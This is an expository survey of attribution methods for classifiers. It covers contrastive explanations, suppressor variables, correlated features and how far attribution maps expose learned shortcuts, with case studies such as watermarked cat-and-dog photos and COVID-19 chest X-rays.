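With both kinds of competition, but not with subtraction, a small change in one weight can abruptly remove a feature from a class's map. If the cougar's weight on fur were 3.1 instead of 3, fur would disappear from the lynx map under Gupta and Arora's rule and under the three-step procedure with all three classes. The pairwise contrast would only move from 0 to −0.1.

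*Hidden in Plain Sight* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The final version reports improvements for 18 attribution methods on 7 network architectures, up to a doubling of the score, on tests that include locating objects in a grid of pictures and randomising the network. More detailed numbers come from the draft, which covered five methods. It arranged four ImageNet pictures in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right picture, where a quarter would be chance:

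| Method (ResNet-50, March 2025 draft) | Alone | With class comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Input × gradient | 0.40 | 0.56 |

These are large gains, but in the draft's test Walter and colleagues gave the method a list of the four classes in the grid, so it had to compare only those. A user with an unfamiliar photograph would not have that list. On ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset, the share of Grad-CAM's attribution that fell on the object rose only from 0.15 to 0.18.

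In the draft's tests that started from a blurred picture and restored the highest-ranked pixels first, the class comparison improved ResNet-50's scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. For an image transformer, the scores stayed level or fell. Walter and colleagues think such tests reward methods that highlight the whole object, whereas their method highlights a part of it, such as the handle of a cup.

In one of their examples, the network recognised a cougar with a probability of 0.99. Guided backpropagation produced maps for "cougar" and "lynx", and removing the pixels highlighted in either map cut the cougar's probability to zero. With class comparison, removing the cougar pixels still cut it to zero, but removing the lynx pixels left it at 0.88. Maps that separate the two classes should behave this way, although a single image is little evidence.

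### Contrasts between regions and concepts

Setpal and Liu build contrastive maps by subtracting one class's HiResCAM map from another's, so the cells add up to the difference between the two logits. The full set of pairwise maps for a class therefore determines its probability:

p_t = 1 / Σ_s exp(−(sum of the cells in the map for t against s))

The sum over s includes t, which contributes exp(0) = 1. For the photograph, the sums are 0, 2 and 4, so the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.135 + 0.018) = 0.867, as expected. A single class's map gives only that class's logit, which is not enough to calculate the probability.

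Setpal and Liu also prove that if a cell in the network's last convolutional layer is zero in every pairwise map for a class, that cell has no influence on the prediction. The patch of the photograph underneath may still matter, because each cell draws on a wide area of the image, including the patches under its neighbours.

The main experiments use the maps to train networks, so they do not directly test whether the maps are faithful. The training loss treats all background evidence as counting against the right class, even when it supports that class. The networks then learn to make the background values in the contrastive maps small. On the Waterbirds dataset, 46 per cent of the map's total absolute value lay outside the bird with standard training, and the new loss reduced this to 13 per cent. Accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds also improved, which suggests that the maps track something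 real. The method doesn't carry over naturally to transformers, because they mix information from across the image.

Visser and colleagues apply the pairwise contrast to concepts instead of pixels. They split a network's late activations into ten recurring patterns for each class, such as a type of coat or a part of the body. They then use integrated gradients, with the absence of all ten as the baseline, to divide the difference between two logits among these concepts. For "beagle" against "English foxhound", one concept that looked useful for recognising beagles actually favoured the foxhound. Another ranked high for beagles but mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart.

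To check the scores, the researchers removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the gap between the two classes' logits more than removing random concepts did. The scores also did better than an ordinary single-class ranking, most clearly for concepts that favoured the foil. The researchers caution against relying on the exact size of the scores, because the ten concepts only approximately reproduce the network's activations.

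### Choosing the next word

Contrasts are also useful for language models, whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) in their vocabulary. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model might predict "are". Much of the text supports "are", whether because it is a verb, because it is plural or because it is in the present tense, and an attribution for its logit combines all of this support. Contrasting "are" with "is" isolates the choice of plural over singular, so "keys" should get most of the credit. Contrasting it with "were" isolates the choice of tense.

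In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), Yin and Neubig developed this approach by adapting gradient methods and word removal to explain why a model preferred one word to another. They checked the results against grammatical rules that make one word depend on an earlier one. The contrastive versions picked out the earlier word better than the non-contrastive versions did. They also helped people guess which of two words a model would choose.

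Visser and colleagues describe a related method that Jacovi and colleagues developed for text classification. It changes the representation instead of the target, keeping only the part of the network's internal state that separates the predicted label from the alternative. It then measures the effect of altering particular words or concepts.

Researchers who study how language models work internally often use the difference between two logits as their target. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this difference to trace how a small model, GPT-2, completes sentences about two people. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This equals log(p_Mary / p_John), so it doesn't depend on the logits of the tens of thousands of other words.

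A contribution of 1.1 to the logit difference makes "Mary" about three times as likely relative to "John". Because the scale is exponential, a contribution five times as large multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 3⁵, or 243. A bar chart of contributions can easily make the larger one's effect look smaller than it is, since its bar is only five times as long.

A contrast between two names omits anything that raises both equally, including whatever led the model to predict a name at all. The weighted contrast would keep that evidence, since it includes the rest of the vocabulary, but it works poorly for near-synonyms. If "car" and "automobile" are the two most likely words, most of the evidence for "car" also supports "automobile" and cancels, leaving an explanation of why the model preferred one wording to the other.

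### Shared evidence and the choice of foil

Likewise, fur gets zero when lynx is compared with cougar, although removing it would greatly lower the classifier's probability for lynx. Someone who sees only "fur 0, tufts 2" could conclude that fur doesn't affect the classifier's output.

Visser and colleagues deal with this by showing each feature's effects on the two logits separately. Fur raises both the lynx and cougar logits by 3, so it does not change the lynx's lead, while tufts raise the lynx logit by 1 and lower the cougar logit by 1. A feature that the classifier ignored would have two zeros, so the display distinguishes shared evidence from irrelevant features. In their beagle example, several concepts had large effects on both the beagle and foxhound logits, and these partly cancelled. When the beagle was compared with the less similar Rhodesian ridgeback, more of the concepts clearly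 favoured the beagle.

This helps, but each half is an attribution for a single logit, so it is arbitrary in the same way as any other single-logit attribution. In the version of the classifier that subtracts 3 · fur from every logit, both of fur's halves are zero, so fur would look irrelevant instead of shared.

A safer way to recover the shared evidence is to compare lynx and cougar, as one group, with the keyboard. The group's score is log(exp(z_lynx) + exp(z_cougar)), and the contrast is that score minus the keyboard's logit. The Shapley values for this difference are 3 for fur and 0.43 for tufts, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. So the classifier predicts an animal rather than a keyboard because of the fur, and a lynx rather than a cougar because of the tufts. Visser and colleagues use similar group scores to check how specific their concepts are. For the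 beagle and the foxhound, altering the most contrastive concepts also shifted the evidence for dogs in general, which suggests that the network has few concepts that separate only those two breeds.

Contrasting lynx with cougar and lynx with keyboard gives opposite rankings, and both are correct because they answer different questions. The need to pick a foil is often called a weakness, but the user normally has some idea of which question to ask. For a misclassified picture, the natural foil is the correct class. The weighted contrast uses the model's probabilities to weight the foils, so the user doesn't have to choose one. This is convenient, but if the network is confidently wrong, the correct class may hold only a tiny share of the remaining probability, and the weighted contrast will barely include it.

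Single-class maps may still be preferable for finding objects. Wang and Wang concede that explanations of the logit locate objects better, while explanations of the probability concentrate on differences between classes. This advantage is unreliable because the shifts and lost signs that Oh and Noh describe can spoil single-class maps too. A contrastive map also shouldn't be judged by how much of the object it covers. If only the ear tufts distinguish the lynx from the cougar, a good map of that decision should highlight the ears and leave out most of the animal.

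## Features a model uses and features that carry information about the class

A zoologist would have no trouble accepting a map that picks out a lynx's ear tufts. Attributions are harder to accept when the top-ranked features make no sense to someone who knows the subject. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a radiologist, who might dismiss a cancer detector as wrong if its attributions highlighted features known to be unrelated to cancer. That could be a mistake, because a perfectly good model can produce such attributions. There are at least six possible causes:

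| Possible cause | What has happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The feature predicts the class in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task | The association disappears in data from another source, and accuracy falls there |
| Suppressor variable | The model uses the feature to remove noise from another one | The feature alone says nothing about the class, but a model retrained without it does worse |
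| Interchangeable features | Several features carry the same information and training happened to favour this one | Retraining moves the credit to a related feature and accuracy stays the same |
| Unsuitable target | The attribution explains a number the specialist was not asking about | The ranking changes when the target is the lead over a likely rival |
| Artefact of the method | Sampling error or an odd baseline produced the ranking | The ranking changes on a rerun, or with another reasonable baseline |
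| Gap in the specialist's knowledge | The feature really is informative and nobody had noticed | The association holds up in new data from several sources |

More than one of these can apply, and the attribution alone rarely shows which ones do. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this point about watermarks on images, where attributions can't be used to distinguish a shortcut from a nuisance.

Artefacts are the easiest to check for. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran the same SHAP calculation for a fixed model and prediction. The explanations varied substantially, even for a confident decision against a credit applicant, in part because SHAP estimates its values from random samples. Disagreement between two different methods is weaker evidence of an artefact because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, such methods often compute different quantities.

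### Suppressor variables

Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can diagnose the disease better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age. Age is then a suppressor variable, and a doctor who knows it is unrelated to the disease may be baffled to see it near the top of a list of the model's most important features. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that lighting could play the same role in photographs.

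Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features. The class z is either 1 or −1, and η is random noise:

x_1 = z + η
x_2 = η

A classifier given only x_2 can do no better than chance, and one given only x_1 will make mistakes when the noise is large. But x_1 − x_2 is exactly z, so the best weights are 1 and −1, and a classifier with these weights is always right.

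For an example from class 1 with noise of −0.8, x_1 is 0.2, x_2 is −0.8, and the score is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros both assign 0.2 to x_1 and 0.8 to x_2, so the uninformative feature gets four times as much attribution as the informative one.

The noise in the two features doesn't have to match perfectly. If the noise has standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and correlation c, the best weights for x_1 and x_2 are in the ratio 1 to −c · s_1/s_2. Wilming and colleagues plot an example with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, which makes the two weights almost equal in size. In this example, a classifier using x_1 alone would be right about 87 per cent of the time, and one using both features would be right about 97 per cent of the time. A developer who deleted x_2 because it looked meaningless would roughly quadruple the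 error rate.

Contrastive explanations don't remove suppressors. Suppose the lynx classifier can't detect tufts directly. It measures how dark the ear tips are, which equals tufts plus shade, and also shade itself, which is unrelated to the species. The lynx and cougar logits now use darkness minus shade in place of tufts. For a tufted animal with a shade of 2, darkness is 3 and the logits are still 4, 2 and 0. The lynx's lead over the cougar is 2 · darkness − 2 · shade, so darkness gets an attribution of 6 and shade gets −4. Fur still cancels, but shade doesn't, because it has opposite weights in the two logits.

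### Which methods credit suppressors

*Explainable AI needs formalization* formalizes the specialist's expectation as a requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a feature significant non-zero credit only when that feature, taken by itself, is statistically associated with the target the model was trained to predict. A method with this property may still give no credit to an associated feature.

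Wilming and colleagues showed that many common methods assign importance to x_2 in the two-feature problem when the noise is correlated. These methods are gradients, LIME, integrated gradients, SHAP, counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that flips the decision) and permutation importance (which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy). The earlier analysis by Kindermans and colleagues, summarised in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, adds layer-wise relevance propagation to the list.

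Conditional SHAP has the same problem, even though it takes account of how features occur together. If the noise in our example follows a standard normal distribution, the expected score is about 0.2 given only that x_1 is 0.2, and 0 given only x_2. Averaging over the two orders gives x_1 a credit of 0.60 and x_2 a credit of 0.40. The informative feature, x_1, now ranks first, but x_2 still gets a large share because it is very useful once x_1 is known.

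The methods that assign x_2 zero importance use the data as well as the model. The Pattern method computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the example, the output equals the class, which is unrelated to x_2, so the covariance is zero. FIRM measures how much the average output changes with a feature's value, which is also zero for x_2.

These derivations assume two classes, a linear model with the best possible weights, and normally distributed noise. They show that LIME and SHAP can credit a feature that has no association with the class. They don't show that either method will mislead on every deep network, or that Pattern will work on one.

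*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea on artificial 64-pixel images. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, while a strong source of noise affected the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner therefore carried no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove noise from the upper left. The researchers scored each method by how well it ranked the class-related pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were nearly always right, LIME and permutation importance scored only about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well, and Pattern and FIRM came close to 1.

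One of the classifiers was a softmax network with two outputs, for which the researchers used the difference between the two classes' weights. Its gradient map also highlighted the upper right corner, so the arbitrary part of a single logit can't explain the highlighting.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution were the best local methods in this test, but their maps for a single image looked much like their average map over the whole dataset and barely resembled the image. The maps showed where the class signal usually is, so they help little in explaining why the model classified that image as it did.

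### Whether crediting a suppressor is a mistake

The obvious reply is that the model does use x_2, since changing x_2 from −0.8 to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.2. An attribution of zero to x_2 would hide this and be useless to a developer who needs to know what happens if the sensor that measures x_2 breaks. By this reasoning, the attribution is faithful, and the specialist's objection concerns only its plausibility.

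That seems right for the function itself, but a model can "use" a feature in two different ways. Across the whole dataset, the output of x_1 − x_2 doesn't vary with x_2, because the model uses x_2 only to cancel the noise in x_1. *Explainable AI needs formalization* applies this to hiring. A non-zero weight on sex could mean that the model treats sex as evidence about how well someone will work, or that it is removing the influence of sex from some other feature. An auditor who sees only the attribution can't tell which, even though the two cases call for opposite verdicts.

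A doctor or zoologist who takes credit as a sign of something in the world can therefore reasonably require the association property. *Explainable AI needs formalization* also calls the property necessary for diagnosing faulty models, which goes too far. The paper accepts that a developer may want to know every feature the model uses. A list of those features should include suppressors.

Another objection comes from Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, and it carries some weight because Haufe helped to formulate the property. Testing features one at a time misses interactions. Suppose two features are each 1 or −1 at random and the class is their product, a version of the logical function exclusive-or. Neither feature alone says anything about the class, but together they determine it completely. Under the association property neither may receive any credit, though no sensible explanation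 could leave them out. (Martin and Haufe's own example uses values of 0 and 1, for which the claim fails, since a single 0 already settles the product.)

This also complicates the check for suppressors in the table, because a feature in an exclusive-or would show the same signs. The relationship between the features can help distinguish the two cases, since a suppressor shares noise with the feature it corrects, whereas the two features in this exclusive-or are unrelated.

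Martin and Haufe argue that the general solution requires knowledge of causes. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrate + 40 · diabetes + noise

Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes. A test reading of 129 after 60 grams of carbohydrate leaves the probability of diabetes at 15 per cent, but the same reading after 20 grams raises it to 99 per cent. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is correct for interpreting the test, but it would be absurd to advise people to eat a large breakfast to avoid diabetes.

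Their alternative, cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. It measures what breakfast would reveal about diabetes if someone had set the glucose level from outside, rather than merely observed it. A level set this way doesn't depend on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast reveals nothing about diabetes and gets zero credit. Glucose still gets credit for being more informative once breakfast is known. When the class is the exclusive-or of two features that cause it, both features keep their credit.

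To compute cc-Shapley values, the user must know which features cause which, and that is often what a scientist hopes to find out. The method also doesn't apply directly to images, because a given pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next. The values describe how the features relate to diabetes itself, so a developer can't use them to find out what a particular trained classifier computes.

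### Interchangeable features

Suppose a classifier receives the same measurement twice. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all give the same score for every real input, because each pair adds up to 2. If the measurement is 1, gradient times input returns the weights, so the second copy can appear useless, decisive, half responsible or opposed to the class. Each attribution is faithful to its own model, and all four models fit the data equally well. The training procedure determines which weights the model learns. For example, a penalty on squared weights leads to (1, 1).

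Both copies are informative, so the association property doesn't help. Conditional Shapley values give each copy half the credit in all four models, because whichever copy comes first reveals the other. But with the weights (2, 0), half the credit goes to a feature that the model ignores. It is safer to report the total credit for the copies as a group, which is 2 in every case.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that under the Shapley axioms, the attributions for a model with several outputs, such as a softmax classifier, must be worked out separately for each output, and copies of a feature can share the credit differently in each one. For example, if the lynx classifier had two copies of fur, training could put the lynx logit's weight of 3 on one copy and the cougar logit's weight of 3 on the other. The predictions would be the same as before, but when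 we contrast lynx with cougar, one copy would get 3 and the other −3, where fur used to get 0. A zoologist would see the same trait under two names, counted both for and against lynx.

Real features are rarely exact copies, but strong correlation has a similar effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it puts every pair of features in order). If two features play the same role in the data, some good models will rely more on one and some on the other. A faithful ranking must follow the model, so it changes when the model is retrained. The only stable alternative is to declare a tie.

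The theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption that such models exist, so it is more useful to ask how often rankings are unstable in practice. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They looked at global importance, the average size of a feature's SHAP values over many inputs. Averaging this over 25 or more retrained models cut the rate of reversals to below 1 per cent and left equivalent features roughly tied. This is a good way to find out which features the data make useful. But a bank that has refused someone a loan has to explain the model it used, which an average over other models can't do.

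### Accurate models that disagree

Different kinds of model can rank features differently even when they predict the same class. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four types of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, with three random seeds. The study compared the models' SHAP feature rankings in pairs, using only inputs for which all five models predicted the same class. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

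The differences affected the top-ranked features, which people would notice. XGBoost (one of the tree ensembles) and the logistic regression predicted the same income class for 200 people in a census dataset, but their top three features differed in 99.5 per cent of cases. XGBoost's were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age, so an auditor looking for sex discrimination would have been alarmed only by the logistic regression's explanations.

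Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model, since a linear model can't represent interactions and a tree can. This is probably part of the explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the numbers suggest:

- The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, so the method changed along with the model. When it used LIME for both on five datasets, the gap in average correlation shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.
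- The control experiment compared pairs of XGBoost models with different seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1.000 in every case. With its default settings XGBoost makes no random choices, so these pairs were probably identical models.
- The models were not equally accurate. The logistic regression averaged 79 per cent and the tree ensembles 82 to 83 per cent.

That study also covers only two-class problems. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used five datasets with between 3 and 26 classes and kept the network design and attribution method fixed. (The "Rashomon effect" is when many different models perform about equally well.) They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, in the order of the training data or in which units were randomly switched off during training. They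 then measured how many top-ranked features two networks shared when both predicted the same class.

Networks with similar accuracy could still rank different features highest. Changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap on the three datasets that were not standard image collections. On the two image collections, the kind of randomness that varied mattered less. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap doesn't prove that two networks work by different mechanisms. A specialist puzzled by a strange feature can test it by retraining the model several times from new starting weights. If the feature ranks highest every time, an accident of training is unlikely, and a shortcut, a suppressor or a real discovery becomes more likely.

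### Tissue markers in a cancer classifier

Padron-Manrique, Oropeza Valdez and Resendis-Antonio (2025), in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Network and Explainable AI for Reducing Tissue-of-Origin Signal*, trained a network to predict from the gene activity in a tumour whether the patient was alive or dead. They hoped to find genes that affect survival in all 33 types of cancer in their data. Gene activity differs far more between tissues than between survivors and non-survivors, so they added a second output that predicted the type of cancer and trained the shared layers to make that prediction inaccurate. The survival predictions were right for about 71 per cent of the patients held out from training.

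Many of the genes that SHAP ranked highest, such as COL1A1, MT-CO1, VIM and ATP1B1, were known markers of particular tissues or highly active in specific tumours. When the researchers grouped patients by SHAP values, the groups matched cancer type rather than survival. Integrated gradients gave similar results.

Padron-Manrique and colleagues argue that the network no longer relied on tissue, and that SHAP and integrated gradients gave misleading results because they work from the raw gene activity. As evidence, they report that during training the second output became worse at identifying cancer types and the internal layers grouped patients less by type. But the network could still contain tissue information that the second output didn't pick up. Some cancers are much deadlier than others, so tissue markers help predict death, and the network may have kept using them as a shortcut.

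The suppressor example suggests another possibility, in which both the network and SHAP are working properly. The score x_1 − x_2 is free of noise, but the attributions for its two terms, z + η and −η, both vary with the noise. Similarly, a network might use tissue markers to correct other genes for their normal level in each tissue. Its predictions would then be free of tissue effects, but its attributions would still group patients by tissue. Interchangeable features could also be involved, since the network had more than 39,000 gene transcripts as inputs and many genes rise and fall together.

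The researchers could start by looking at one type of cancer at a time, which rules out the effect of differences between cancer types. If a marker is still associated with survival within a type, it may be a real finding that they dismissed too quickly. If it isn't, they could change the inputs to test whether the network uses the markers as a shortcut or as suppressors. Changing only the markers should alter the prediction in either case. Shifting every gene from its normal level in one tissue to its normal level in another should alter the prediction if the network relies on a shortcut, but leave it roughly unchanged if the markers are suppressors.

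## Whether attribution maps reveal shortcuts

The best-known evidence that attribution maps can expose a shortcut comes from photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that feeds statistics about small image patches into a linear classifier. (Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's posture.) The comparison used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The two models recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 82 and 80 per cent respectively.

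Heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network and the Fisher vector classifier recognized horses differently. On one photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag like this, and nobody had noticed the tags when setting up the benchmark.

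Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

Retellings sometimes exaggerate how much the Fisher vector classifier relied on tags to identify horses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a classifier that identified horses almost perfectly because of the tags, but four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. For many of those, the classifier relied on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition.

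### What the horse example assumes

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) concludes from the horse example that explanations help people detect biases that a good test score hides. This assumes that a map highlights a region because the model learned to rely on it. The edited pictures confirm this for the Fisher vector classifier. But the map alone is no evidence of a shortcut if a model that ignores tags would produce the same highlighting.

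The neural network provides a partial control, because it did not use the tag and its map did not highlight it. However, the two models had very different designs, and the researchers used different propagation rules to explain them. A better control would compare networks of the same design, trained with and without the shortcut.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues ran this comparison in *Feature salience*. They trained small image networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with 25 networks for each of three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the class-linked version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of each class did, and the third version had no watermarks.

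The table shows each group's AUROC, which is the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Training pictures | Tested on class-linked | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

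The networks in the first row used the watermark, since they did much worse when it stopped predicting the class. The shortcut was effective on the class-linked pictures, where a classifier that used only the watermark would score 0.80.

Clark and colleagues then explained every test picture twice, once with the watermark and once without. They used integrated gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, Gradient SHAP (a randomised relative of integrated gradients) and deconvolution (an older relative of guided backpropagation). To score a map, they divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole picture. A score of 2 means that a watermark pixel got twice as much as a typical pixel. These are the average scores for watermarked cats:

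| Method | Class-linked training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP (ε-rule) | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP (αβ-rule) | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark in every setting, most strongly for networks trained on images without it. When the watermark was absent from the test image, the same pixels scored between 0.97 and 1.24. The edge filter in the last row gave similar scores, although it measures only how sharply neighbouring pixels differ and doesn't use a classifier.

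Whether a picture had a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the method. Among networks trained with watermarks, whether the watermark was class-linked or balanced in training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. When networks trained without watermarks were included, the training setting explained 8 to 31 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience (how much a structure stands out in the picture) rather than what the model learned.

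The networks trained without watermarks are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Their AUROC fell when watermarks appeared, so the unfamiliar marks affected their output, and a faithful map should attribute some of that output to them. The balanced networks are better evidence, because watermarks hardly affected their performance. They may still have used some watermark pixels as suppressors to recover the picture underneath. Even so, a developer looking for shortcuts would still have trouble, because the map of a harmless network looks much like the map of a faulty one.

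### Bright pixels and black baselines

In another test, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule now gave the watermark's pixels less attribution than the same pixels without a watermark. Integrated gradients did too, except for the networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still highlighted the watermark.

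The zero baseline probably explains much of this. With that baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value. If a watermark pixel has a value of 0.9 and an average gradient of 0.5, its attribution is 0.45. With the encoding reversed, its value is 0.1 and its average gradient is −0.5, so its attribution shrinks to −0.05, although the network treats it the same way. Part of what Clark and colleagues call salience may therefore come from the zero baseline, which Sarpong and Commey already advise against for images.

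A better baseline for this question is the same picture without the watermark. The attributions then add up to the change in the score that the watermark causes, which is about zero if the network ignores it. However, this works only for someone who already suspects the watermark.

The lightness study has a similar problem. Clark and colleagues trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles in 30,000 photographs, with separate inputs for hue, lightness and saturation. In one version, they linked lightness to class by darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this version scored 0.97 on photographs altered the same way, but 0.64 when darkening and brightening were equally common in both classes.

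Darkness was as useful a clue as brightness, so a map that tracked the shortcut should have given lightness extra credit in both kinds of picture. Four of the five methods gave it more credit in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The baseline of zeros may again explain this, because the lightness values of a dark picture are already close to zero. Only deconvolution gave lightness more credit in both kinds of picture when the network had learned the shortcut, and it showed no noticeable difference when the network had not.

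### Signed and contrastive maps

Clark and colleagues took absolute values because they wanted a general measure of importance, not one for a particular class. This discards the signs of the attributions, which could help to identify a shortcut. Suppose a watermark has four pixels. They might contribute 2, 1, 2 and 1 to the dog's lead over the cat in a network that uses the watermark as evidence of a dog, and 2, −1, −2 and 1 in a network that doesn't use it. The absolute values add up to 6 in both networks, but the signed values add up to 6 in the first and 0 in the second.

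Signed totals might do better at separating the class-linked networks from the balanced ones, since a shortcut should push the prediction consistently towards one class, but *Feature salience* doesn't report them.

A contrastive target could also remove some false alarms. The networks had one output per class and were trained with cross-entropy, which implies a softmax. If a watermark raised the dog and cat logits equally, like the snow in the earlier example, it would get no credit in a contrast between the two classes. Contrastive maps would probably be only a partial remedy, because they would not fix the problem with dark pixels or remove credit from suppressors.

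Neither classifier in the horse example used a softmax. The Fisher vector model consisted of 20 separate classifiers, one per kind of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced the network's softmax layer with a loss suited to pictures that contain several objects. The example therefore provides little evidence about single logits in a softmax classifier.

### A ball next to the cat

The watermark study seems to have drawn no direct reply, but an earlier experiment had a quite different result. In *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021) added a ball to every cat picture in a collection of cats and dogs, placing it at random where it didn't overlap the cat. They trained two kinds of network on these pictures and on the originals. Without the ball, the accuracy of the networks that had learned the shortcut fell from 99 to 74 per cent for one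 design and from 97 to 80 per cent for the other.

They applied Grad-CAM, Score-CAM (a gradient-free version), integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation to the same pictures, with the ball. The ball got roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the attribution in the ordinary networks and 30 to 80 per cent in the networks that had learned the shortcut, while the cat's share fell from 70–90 to 20–50 per cent. The ball stood out equally in both cases, so its salience can't explain the difference.

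The strength of the shortcut is a more likely reason for the disagreement with the watermark study than the use of absolute values. The ball appeared in every cat picture and no dog picture, while the watermark was wrong for a fifth of each class. The ball networks had also been pretrained on a large collection of other photographs, which may have taught them to ignore irrelevant objects unless they were useful. Absolute values don't explain the disagreement because Schaaf and colleagues squared the pixel attributions from integrated gradients and relevance propagation, which also removes the sign.

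*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a design that could help settle this. It adds a coloured block to 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the training pictures and trains a separate classifier at each level, though it tests attributions to concepts rather than to pixels.

The dog pictures in the ball experiment also show that a map can be falsely reassuring. The maps put most of the attribution on the dog, as they did for the ordinary networks. But in one of the networks with the shortcut, replacing the highest-ranked regions of dog pictures with random values had no effect on the prediction. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the networks decided almost entirely by the ball. If so, they recognised a dog by the absence of a ball, which a map can't highlight because there are no ball pixels in the picture.

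### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee noticed that many of these networks had learned from positive and negative images that came from different sources, so any difference between the sources could serve as a shortcut (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). They trained similar networks on 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and about 112,000 negative images from a single American hospital. The networks lost about half of their predictive performance on images from other sources.

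To find out why, they used expected gradients, with COVID-negative images as baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few changed the odds as much. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of an image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

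This is much stronger evidence than a heat map, and it doesn't depend on the map being right. The map helped identify which parts of the image to test. These networks had 15 outputs, one per condition, each trained with its own yes-or-no loss, which implies separate sigmoids rather than a softmax.

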